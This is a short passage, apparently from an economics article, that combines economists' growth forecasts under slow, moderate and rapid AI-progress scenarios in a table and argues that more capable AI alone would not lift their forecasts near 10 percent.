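Economists' median forecasts for average growth in 2025–2029 were 2.0 percent with slow AI progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. The table combines these medians with different probabilities for the three scenarios to estimate roughly whether economists would forecast a boom if they answered again today.

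| Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Implied growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 47% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.3% |

The first row uses the survey's own probabilities and matches the economists' overall forecast. The last row assumes they are certain of rapid progress, and their forecast is still only 3.3 percent. The proofs of autumn 2026 give economists good reason to expect more capable AI, but that alone wouldn't bring their forecasts near 10 percent. They would also have to change their minds about how quickly businesses and governments can use such AI, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis provides little evidence about that.
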